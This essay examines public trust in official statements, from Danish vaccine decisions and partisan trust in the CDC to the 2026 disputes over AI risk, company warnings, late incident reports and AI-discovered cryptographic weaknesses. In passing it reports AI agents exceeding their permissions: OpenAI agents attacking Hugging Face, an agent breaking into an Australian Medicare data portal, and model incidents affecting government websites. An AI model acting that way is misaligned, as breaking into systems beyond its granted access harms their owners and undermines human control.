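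Denmark suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine on 11 March, and on 14 April it became the first country to drop it from its programme altogether. Søren Brostrøm, the head of the Danish Health Authority, said that the vaccine worked but that about one recipient in 40,000 seemed to suffer a serious clotting problem. He said Denmark could do without it because the epidemic was under control and other vaccines were available, but that he would have used it in a country with more infections. In May Denmark also left the Johnson and Johnson vaccine out of its main programme, and the two decisions delayed vaccination by several weeks.

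Kim Sønderskov and colleagues, who were surveying Danes when the suspension began, found that willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine held up. Danes kept getting vaccinated after the Danish authority dropped one vaccine from its programme. By September, when Denmark lifted its last restrictions, nearly three quarters of the whole population had completed their vaccination, compared with just over half of Americans.

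This fits what Petersen and colleagues found in their experiments, but Denmark differs from France or the United States in other ways. Danes trusted their authorities before the pandemic, the main political parties did not fight over vaccines, and the government had enough doses of other brands. The same was true of Norway, which dropped AstraZeneca in May 2021, and Ihlen and colleagues report that trust in its authorities stayed high throughout 2020 and 2021. Openness may work best where people already expect officials to be honest, so the Nordic countries are a poor guide to its effects elsewhere.

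Uptake can also conceal distrust. Bookings in France surged in July 2021 after President Emmanuel Macron announced that people would need proof of vaccination, recovery or a negative test to enter cafés and board long-distance trains. Someone who got vaccinated to go to a café may have trusted the government no more than before. Denmark also used such passes for part of 2021, although its surveys recorded willingness to be vaccinated as well as uptake.

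### Trust in American health agencies

In January 2026 only 47 per cent of Americans trusted the CDC at least a fair amount for reliable information about vaccines, according to KFF (2026), a health research organisation. Thirty-eight per cent were confident that federal health agencies based their decisions on science rather than officials' personal views. In CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes*, KFF's president, Drew Altman, compares the 47 per cent with the 85 per cent who trusted the CDC six years earlier. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier question was about the coronavirus. The table shows the change by party.

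| Survey | Democrats who trust the CDC | Republicans who trust the CDC |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 (on the coronavirus) | about 85% | 90% |
| September 2023 (on vaccines) | 88% | about 40% |
| April 2025 (on vaccines) | 70% | 51% |
| January 2026 (on vaccines) | 55% | 43% |

By September 2023, trust had roughly halved among Republicans but had not fallen among Democrats. Both had heard the same officials, so trust should have fallen in both parties if the reversal on masks and the overconfident claims about vaccines had been the main causes. Trust in Fauci had already split by party in 2020. Between April and September of that year, as Donald Trump and his allies criticised him, the share of Republicans who trusted him fell from about three quarters to about half, while the share of Democrats rose slightly. Messaging mistakes may have given Republicans reasons for distrust, but party loyalty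 seems to have determined who acted on them.

The change of president in January 2025 provided further evidence of partisanship. Between 2023 and April 2025, by which time Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, had become health secretary, trust in the CDC fell by 18 points among Democrats and rose by about 10 among Republicans. Most of the agency's new vaccine policies came later, so people were apparently judging the CDC partly by who was in charge of it, as the theory that social trust rests on shared values would predict.

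Trust among Republicans then fell by 8 points under a Republican president, so partisanship does not explain the drop. Meanwhile, the government had begun to change its vaccine advice. Between October 2025 and January 2026, when it issued a new childhood schedule, it reduced the number of diseases covered by routine vaccination from 17 to 11. Kennedy predicted that the new schedule would rebuild trust in public health. Among the half of adults who had heard about it, 53 per cent told KFF that it made them trust federal health agencies less, and 14 per cent said it made them trust the agencies more.

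Those answers probably overstate the effect of the new schedule. Overall trust in the CDC was about the same in January 2026 as in September 2025, before the changes began. Over those months, trust fell by 9 points among Democrats but hardly moved among Republicans and independents. People who dislike a policy may tell a pollster that it lowered their trust in an agency they already trusted little. The Republican decline came before September, so the new schedule cannot have caused it.

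For years the CDC's website stated that vaccines do not cause autism, in line with the scientific consensus. In November 2025, under pressure from the Trump administration, the agency changed the page to emphasise that science had not ruled out a link. Robert Böhm, a psychologist at the University of Vienna, and colleagues randomly gave 2,989 American adults the old page, the new page or neither. LISAvienna's *Communication from the US health authority CDC fuels scepticism about vaccines* reports that people who read the new page thought side effects more likely, were less willing to have vaccines and trusted the CDC less. Because the pages were assigned at random, neither party loyalty nor the rest of the government's policy can explain the difference.

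This is consistent with the finding that openness about bad news builds trust. Petersen and colleagues tested openness about a vaccine's actual drawbacks, while the new page raised doubts that the evidence does not support, a distinction that Cornelia Betsch, one of Böhm's co-authors, also makes. Honesty about uncertainty means describing it accurately, because an authority can mislead people by exaggerating doubt as well as by hiding it. The team recommends that health authorities document significant changes to their messages, explain how any uncertainty fits with the rest of the research, and test new wording on the public before publishing it.

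Distrust of the CDC has not become general distrust of vaccines. In January 2026, 82 per cent of Americans were confident that the polio vaccine was safe for children and 81 per cent said the same of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, with at least eight in ten in each party. For the COVID-19 vaccine, the figure was 79 per cent among Democrats but only 28 per cent among Republicans. Many Democrats now distrust the CDC because they still believe its earlier advice on vaccines.

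## Official reassurance about AI

The Trump administration raised doubts about vaccines that the evidence did not support, but it mostly told Americans they had little to fear from AI. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". By September 2026 the president was calling the fear of an AI catastrophe a hoax, while some of his senior officials were meeting almost daily to discuss the dangers of AI.

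### Dropping the word "safety"

Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the institute, set up in 2023 to test advanced models, would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or free speech. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute's American counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

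Both bodies kept testing models for dangerous abilities, and the British institute continued to fund research on keeping AI systems under human control. Renaming them therefore did not mean that officials had stopped believing in the danger. But the word "security" suggests an enemy who misuses a technology, so it draws attention away from unintended harm caused by AI systems.

In Washington, policy changed along with vocabulary. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI oversight soon after taking office. The Information describes him signing a replacement beside David Sacks, the venture investor he had made his AI "czar", who told him "We got to win." In an order against state AI laws, Trump wrote of a race with adversaries for supremacy and said that companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" (Federal Register, 2025). *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks went further,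 attributing the alarm about AI to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe.

### Alarm inside the White House

In spring 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model to only about 50 companies because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell convened finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* The White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to give 120 companies access, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports. In June an official confirmed that Mythos had found weaknesses in classified government systems during testing, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos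 model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

Officials disagreed about vetting new AI models. In May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a review process for AI like the one for new drugs, and colleagues quickly played down his remark, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). Trump was about to sign an order on vetting them when Sacks, who had left his post but still advised him, talked him out of it. Sacks feared that even voluntary vetting would work like a licence, and that a later administration could make it compulsory, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026).

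In June Trump signed a weaker order, under which developers can choose to let the government vet their most advanced models for up to a month before release. Ten days later the administration told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic thought this was unwarranted but complied by switching the models off for all its customers.

*The Wall Street Journal* published the fullest account of the private alarm on 17 September, and Hindustan Times republished it as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). Raw Story's summary, *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), reports that one senior official called Mythos a "red flashing light" and that officials held urgent calls around the clock for days. Bessent, then-White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others kept meeting almost daily to discuss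 risks and safeguards. Officials reportedly became more worried about models acting outside human control after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, in July.

The newspaper relied on unnamed people, some of whom may have wanted to win an argument with Sacks. But *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis et al., 2026) had reported Bessent's private alarm in May, four months before the public quarrel. The government also restricted Anthropic's models, which suggests that the worry was real, although it was fighting the company over military contracts at the time and may have had other reasons.

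### The "hoax" posts

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei called for slower AI development, and two days later Trump replied with six social media posts. He dismissed claims of "AI taking over the World", AI destroying humanity and "all other things bad" as a hoax, and compared them with warnings about climate change and the investigation into his first campaign's links to Russia. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he also called opponents of the technology traitors.

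Bessent and his colleagues had been alarmed mostly by the prospect of attacks on banks, power grids and water systems. Someone can take that danger seriously and still find a robot takeover absurd, so the private meetings do not prove that Trump's main claim was false reassurance. But this reasoning does not apply to his phrase "all other things bad," which also covers cyberattacks. ABC News reports that in the same series of posts he claimed credit for stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, so he evidently thought that an AI company could do harm.

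"Hoax" also implies that the people giving the warning know it is untrue. That is hard to reconcile with Coxon leaving before his Anthropic shares vested. Trump could have said he thought the researchers were mistaken, which would have been a fair opinion on a question nobody can settle.

The worked example implies that a listener who thinks Trump would call any inconvenient danger a hoax should learn nothing from the posts and stay as worried as before. A listener who agrees with him about climate change and Russia will think he has a good record and may worry less.

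On his podcast, *All-In*, Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks also suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". By then Sacks held no White House job, but he co-chaired the president's science council, so listeners could reasonably treat his remarks as close to official.

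The Pentagon's campaign against Sinovac relied on false identities, but Coxon and Hubinger used their own names. Even if several researchers had agreed on the timing of their warning, that would not make it less likely to be true.

Trump and Sacks also disagreed about the companies' motives. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If regulation would have that effect, Amodei and Altman were speaking against their own interests. Sacks thinks the warnings serve the large companies, presumably because new rules would burden their smaller and more open rivals more heavily. In that case, the companies lose little by issuing the warnings, which therefore deserve less weight.

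### The case for reassurance

The administration's main argument is the race with China. Trump says that the United States leads by "a pretty good period" and would be in a very bad position if it lost. If Chinese companies would build the same systems anyway, an American slowdown would do little to reduce the danger and would give up the influence that comes with being ahead. Altman rejects this argument, writing that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". Just before Trump's posts, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI endangered China's security and singled out Mythos. Chen has his own reasons to present American models as a threat, but Beijing plainly had concerns of its own.

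The second argument is about growth. The AI industry is building data centres, chip factories and power plants, and share prices fell on the morning of the posts because investors expected construction to slow. In eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026), Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, says he believes the White House is genuinely worried that a public backlash could stifle a main source of growth and hand technological dominance to China.

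Alarm can also lead to bad decisions about safety. After the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, more than 100 cybersecurity specialists asked it to reverse the decision. They wrote that other models could do similar work and that defenders were losing some of their best tools while adversaries advanced. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) similarly described the administration's goal as getting "the best and safest tech" into use quickly to defeat threats.

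*The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports critics' claim that Trump listens only to investors. White House spokesman Kush Desai replied that Trump hears from a variety of experts and that his open line to technology leaders was a major reason America's lead had grown.

These are serious reasons for building AI quickly, and Trump could give all of them while admitting that the danger is real. A president who said "this may go badly wrong, but I think losing to China would be worse" would pass the publicity test, and voters could weigh the trade-off, though they might decide against him. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 86 per cent of Americans thought AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and only 9 per cent disagreed. Such public opinion gives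 a politician a motive to deny the danger instead of defending the trade-off.

### Britain's answer

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, shares some of Trump's scepticism. At his party's conference in late September, when asked about Coxon's warning, he said that it took "quite significant and severe" steps of logic to reach a threat to human existence. He was more worried about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that go beyond what people have asked of them.

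Yet he also said that when people in the laboratories are very worried, "you have to take that seriously". *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that he urged countries to strengthen their defences and called testing "good but clearly insufficient", although testing is the main work of his government's institute. That admission went against his interest, and he will have little to retract if a serious accident happens.

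Britain has interests too. It hopes to host negotiations about AI, which gives it some reason to stress the danger. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered the country as an honest broker between competing national interests, and it wants to lead talks on AI when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It also has fewer leading AI companies to protect than the United States.

### From "AI" to "SI"

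Trump first complained about the name "artificial intelligence" in July 2025, when he said he could not stand the word "artificial" because the technology was "pure genius". He told the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that American documents would now use "super", which he called more accurate, and the State Department told its diplomats to change their texts. A week later, he signed an executive order instructing the executive branch to use the new term and "not acknowledge" the old one in any applicable setting, as far as the law allows (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). Trump wrote in the order that official language should reflect the technology's "limitless opportunities".

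The order does not bind companies, but on 8 October Trump said that the White House would consider anyone who refused the term an "ENEMY". He did not explain what that would mean, though his staff had already restricted the Associated Press's access after it kept the name "Gulf of Mexico". Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) reports that other companies said they would use "SI" with the president and federal agencies, and that some of them doubted the term would spread further.

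Lawler describes the rebrand as part of an effort by political and business leaders to counter the public backlash. Trump may simply dislike the old word, since he was complaining about it more than a year before the September quarrel. He also explained his reasons in public, so whether the name is manipulative depends on whether officials believe what it implies. According to Ronald Kline, a historian at Cornell University, "super intelligence" means going beyond human intelligence.

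The new name could also make warnings harder to phrase. Researchers had long used "superintelligence" for a future system much more capable than people, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made it the title of a 2014 book about how such a system could escape human control. An official who now wants to warn that superintelligence may be near has to use the same word the government uses for a chatbot. Dubé thinks the choice could also backfire because if "artificial" frightens people, "super" sounds worse.

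On 13 November a telecommunications failure led the authorities to stop flights across the United States. At a briefing, a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, whether AI might be involved. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," he replied, and added that nobody could rule anything out yet. He was honest about the uncertainty, but his remark about the name got the attention. Users of the social network Bluesky mocked him for worrying about the president's branding while no planes were flying. Hendrix thought that Mullin might have been half joking. A few mocking posts are not evidence that the public trusted him less, but he did correct the reporter's wording before answering the question.

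### A safety accord after the "hoax"

On the day he signed the renaming order, Trump also announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding" and compared to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary, although it leaves room for later laws.

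Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Trump also created a task force to coordinate policy. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the task force has to reconcile sharply divided factions in his Cabinet.

A government that considers a risk a hoax would not usually ask six companies to accept audits against it. Someone who followed both events could conclude that Trump had changed his mind, that he had only ever meant that the more extreme predictions were a hoax, or that he wanted to calm the public without imposing rules. Shoppers also received mixed signals about EDB in 1984, but most of the mixed signals about AI came from Trump himself, about two weeks apart.

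### Asking executives to say less

*Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that politicians and staff in both parties also wanted AI founders to stop talking about catastrophe and concentrate on building safe products. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, wrote to Amodei to complain of his "panic-inducing commentary". Senator John Curtis, another Republican, said that the companies were bungling their efforts to sell the technology.

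The Democrats Curi quotes by name had different concerns. Representative Ro Khanna objected to executives who, he said, wanted the world to accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Senator Chris Murphy wanted his party to campaign against the industry's political spending. Neither asked for fewer warnings, so that request seems to have come mainly from Republicans and anonymous sources.

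Administration officials also objected to how late Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its models had affected government websites. Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September without mentioning the incidents, and the company told officials about them only on 8 October. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the government once it had finished its reviews. Officials can reasonably ask a company to talk less about extinction and report incidents sooner, since they can act on a report.

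The request is more troubling when it comes from people with power over the company. By October, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Sacks had endorsed a political operation with more than $100 million to spend, partly on punishing candidates who wanted stricter regulation. An executive who goes silent under such pressure may still believe the danger is real, and the public would have no way of knowing. Some people in the laboratories also fear that Americans will come to hear any warning about catastrophic risk as opposition to Trump.

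### What the polls can show

Polls need separate questions to measure whether people believe the government's reassurances, its warnings, and warnings from others. The polls published in autumn 2026 only partly cover these.

| Poll | Interviews or publication | Finding | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 29 July to 10 August | 44% trust information from federal agencies at least a moderate amount | Government statements in general, reassurances and warnings alike, before the "hoax" posts |
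| YouGov, cited by Lawler | Week of the renaming order | 53% think "artificial intelligence" the better term, 9% "super intelligence" | Liking for the new name, and none of the three kinds of belief |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 30 September | 73% are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Belief in the president's reassurance and in outsiders' warnings, combined |
| Quinnipiac, cited by eNCA | By 9 October | 25% of voters are satisfied with Trump's approach to AI, 58% are not | Approval of policy, which people can withhold while believing what he says |

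The 73 per cent includes 38 per cent who were very concerned. If the posts were meant to end the public's fear, they had not done so two weeks later. But the poll gives no earlier figure for the same question, so we cannot tell whether the posts reduced concern, increased it or had no effect. Quinnipiac did repeat one question from March, and the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had hardly changed, at 53 per cent. Between the two polls, Americans had heard about the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation as well as the president's reassurance, so opposite effects on opinion could have cancelled out.

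People can also be concerned about AI without believing the most dramatic warnings. When asked which worried them more, 52 per cent of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. Concern does not depend on trusting the industry either, since only 24 per cent had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies.

AP-NORC (2026), a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's NORC, has the clearest data on trust by party. Between 2024 and 2026 the share of Republicans who trusted federal information at least moderately rose from 26 to 49 per cent, while among Democrats it fell from 72 to 41 per cent. The survey had 1,036 respondents, so the margin of error for each party is probably around seven points, far smaller than either change. Torres (2026) reports in *State of the Facts 2026* that the share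 of people with high trust also fell on every subject listed, including health care, where it went from 26 to 16 per cent.

Researchers measured the change a month before the posts, so the posts cannot have caused it, and the survey did not cover government statements on AI. It does show that many Democrats had already stopped believing federal information when Trump posted, so they were unlikely to accept his reassurance, while Republicans had become more willing to trust the government. As with the CDC, much of the change probably reflects which party holds the White House.

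Republicans did not all follow him on AI, however. *Fortune* reported in May that regulation divided his supporters. The Quinnipiac release does not break down the figures on standards by party, but about 27 per cent of American adults are Republicans, according to Gallup. Even if all of the 9 per cent who opposed independent safety standards were Republicans, only about a third of Republicans would have opposed them.

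To measure the posts' effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read them, as Böhm and colleagues did with the CDC's old and new pages on autism. They could show one group the "hoax" posts, another a statement like Narayan's and a third nothing. Everyone would then read a warning about AI from a federal agency and another from an independent scientist, and rate how much they believed each. If the posts made people doubt only the next reassurance, belief in the agency's warning should not fall. If they led people to see AI risk as a partisan subject, belief in both warnings should fall among Republicans and might rise among Democrats.

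## AI warnings that the public cannot check

People who ignored the president's "hoax" posts could still have doubted the AI warnings of 2026, because many came from companies that sell the technology. People who cannot inspect a model have to judge the speaker instead, and these companies had a lot of money at stake. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November. Just over two weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, but they withheld the evidence.

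### The argument that catastrophe sells

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer scientific findings about smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, argues that AI executives instead talk up a future catastrophe to draw attention away from harms their products already cause.

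His argument starts in early 2023, when politicians were discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union's draft AI Act threatened the companies' profits. He notes that official papers on AI risk from Washington in 2016 and Brussels in 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. That observation is the firmest part of his case, since anyone can read the papers.

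He then argues that warnings of extinction made present harms look small and implied that only the companies could control what they had built. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023 and praised voluntary rules. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken the AI Act. But the Act adopted in 2024 still regulates uses such as hiring software. The warnings also brought the companies some regulation, even if the companies hoped to avoid it. The Act gives developers of the most powerful general-purpose models duties that the Commission's 2021 draft did not contain.

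Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives meant what they said, because those who called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 did not observe one. That charge fits Elon Musk, who signed the call and founded an AI company the same year. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign it, but in May they signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war and did not call for a halt to development. Amodei argues that careful companies should build the most powerful AI before careless ones do. Both a person who believed this and a cynic would keep building, so the companies' continued work is weak evidence about their sincerity. Lawsuits eventually forced tobacco companies to release internal papers showing what they knew. Kayser-Bril has no such papers from AI companies and infers the executives' motive from how they benefit.

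In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, dismisses the danger itself as "nonsense with no basis in fact." He lists catastrophes that never came, including the age of famine that the *New Republic* announced in 1964, and says companies and commentators have learned that frightening stories win attention. The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. He also mocks a pundit's 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions in a short time, but COVID-19 arrived within a year and killed 7 million people by Lewis's own count. The pundit exaggerated the death toll, yet a government that had listened would have been better prepared.

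Kayser-Bril thinks the warnings keep regulation away, while Lewis thinks they lead to needless rules that will stifle economies. If Lewis is right, a company that gives such warnings is speaking against its own interest.

Both could be partly right if companies want only the rules that suit them, which is close to Sacks's view. An AI safety bill that Anthropic proposed in October 2026 gives that view some support. According to Curi, the bill would have let federal law override state AI laws, a step the company had broadly opposed until then, and it defined a catastrophic incident as one that caused at least 50 deaths. Anthropic's head of public affairs later retreated from parts of the bill. Critics disliked the threshold, but California and other states had already defined AI catastrophes by the number of deaths.

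Another, simpler argument is that the warnings help AI companies raise money. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, from March 2026, observes that portraying AI as immensely powerful and dangerous suggests that only a few companies can build it safely, which appeals to investors. Anthropic had raised $30 billion the month before, at a valuation of $380 billion. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, called the gloomy talk "part fundraising", along with self-justification and some ego. But investors also lose money if governments take the warnings seriously. Share prices fell in September after Amodei called for slower development, which weakens the argument that the warnings are a sales pitch.

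### What the warnings cost

The companies' defenders reply that talk of catastrophe makes the public hostile and invites regulation. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters, 26 per cent viewed AI positively, a smaller share than viewed ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, positively. Several AI chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election. In a September Quinnipiac University poll that offered four options for the pace of development, 30 per cent of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

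*What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks people view AI badly because the industry has not yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases, and that he does not blame the warnings. Gioino disagrees. She writes that by the 1930s American airlines kept mountains, night flights and maintenance work out of their advertisements because these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am broke this rule in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people, and the industry stopped using the word "safe".

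She thinks Anthropic is making a similar mistake. One of its television advertisements showed a burning house, and then rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Altman said he had thought it was satire. She argues that engineers, investors and corporate customers may see such messages as a sign of diligence, while everyone else takes them to mean that the whole industry is dangerous.

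Airlines can leave safety out of their advertisements because public inspectors certify their aircraft and investigators publish reports on crashes. AI companies have nobody comparable to vouch for them. If they stopped mentioning the danger of AI, the public would know less about it and have no better reason to trust the companies.

Gioino's point about audiences helps in judging motives. The claim "Our model is safer than theirs" promotes a product, and listeners should discount it as they would an advertisement. A call for binding limits on every company would also restrict the speaker's own, so it deserves more weight. But a company that expects to cope with the limits better than its rivals may still gain from them.

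Quinnipiac also found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none. Only 3 per cent trusted them a lot. People who believe that a company is building a machine that might kill everybody have good reason to distrust its leaders, so these figures do not show how many people disbelieve the leaders' warnings. The poll did not ask whether distrust of the leaders made people doubt those warnings.

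### Late reports

Companies also lose credibility by reporting their own failures late. An official accused Anthropic of "hiding the ball" over the incidents on government websites. The company published a blog post about them on the evening of Friday 9 October, a day after telling the government and six weeks before its shares went on sale. Curi reports that Friday-night announcements and weekend posts had become normal for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Regulators wondered whether the companies were trying to bury bad news before selling shares or did not understand Washington.

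In its defence, Anthropic said it had waited to finish its reviews. Companies also complain that the administration's procedure for reporting incidents is unclear, and Anthropic says it is helping Trump's task force develop a better one. Reviews take time, and a company that reports an unconfirmed incident may have to retract the report, but it can report in stages. European data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator about a personal data breach and lets it supply missing details later.

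OpenAI took longer. In June 2026 one of its agents broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported that month. A company determined to hide such incidents would not have published them, but most of the cases dated from May or June.

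When a company is slow to report incidents, the public learns less from the months in which it reports nothing. Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance of a serious incident in any month. If it reports every incident within days, people can take a month without a report as good news. If it takes three months to report, there is a 27 per cent chance on any given day that it has at least one unreported incident. When it does issue a warning, people may ask why it chose that moment. If they conclude that it times its warnings to suit itself, they will discount all of them, including the true ones.

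Employees can fill some of these gaps, as Coxon did, if they feel free to talk. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found they broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press (October 2026).

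Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because the messages that would settle it are confidential. OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals, since a company must protect some secrets, including those that would help an attacker. But its remaining staff have to guess what they may disclose, and the three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. If cautious employees say nothing, the public may mistake their silence for confidence in the company's safety.

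### The encryption findings

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. It depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, could solve some of them, so the US government has approved newer "post-quantum" standards that use different mathematics.

Two separate discoveries became public in one week. On Monday 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers called the attack impractical, while Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the underlying mathematics over the long run. On Wednesday the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive American ones, urged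 operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said it was doing so because AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use.

Many readers could not tell whether the NSA meant Monday's discovery or another one. Its practical advice was clearer. It told operators to list the algorithms they use, update their systems and decide what to do about equipment they cannot update, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). On the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The statement is consistent with the advisory, because replacing cryptography takes years and organisations may have to start well before an attack is possible. But the agencies did not explain this clearly enough, and people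 heard both a warning of an emergency and a reassurance.

Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the NSA's advice. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, wrote that officials had briefed him and that he could not share all the details. He told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older cryptographic methods, was affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects this and other reactions. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the advisory's wording that common elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that the attack did not need a quantum computer.

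Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement on Saturday 5 December. They disclosed that:

- each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some existing cryptography while testing unreleased models;
- the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and had nothing to do with Monday's paper;
- they had reported them to the government and consulted it on what to publish and when;
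- they would move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the cryptographic algorithms or disclose their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that nobody had said whether the findings weakened the algorithms or broke them. It is also unclear from the statement whether the two companies found the same flaw, which would mean that each had confirmed the other's work.

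With little information available, people had speculated, and some online feared that banks and much of the internet would become vulnerable within days or weeks. Bitcoin, which uses elliptic-curve signatures to prove ownership, fell sharply, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose. According to a news report that Tsai quotes, somebody emptied four wallets that had been untouched for nearly 17 years, moving 50 bitcoins from each to more secure kinds of address. By Saturday, a US official was telling Caputo and colleagues that "the world is not ending" and that people did not need to hoard food.

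These reactions suggest that some people gave the warning more weight than the accompanying reassurance, as people near Three Mile Island had done. Market prices are only a rough guide to what people believe, though. Traders who are calm themselves may sell because they expect others to be frightened, and even a small chance of theft is enough to lower a coin's price.

The public also learned that the warning was not new to officials. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration and the AI companies had been discussing the subject in private since the summer. In VandeHei's account, the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and the administration asked them to pause. It was unclear whether they all did. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that two days later the NSA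 disputed reports of such a request. If VandeHei is right about the timing, officials were probably discussing a serious AI danger in secret when the president dismissed AI risks in September.

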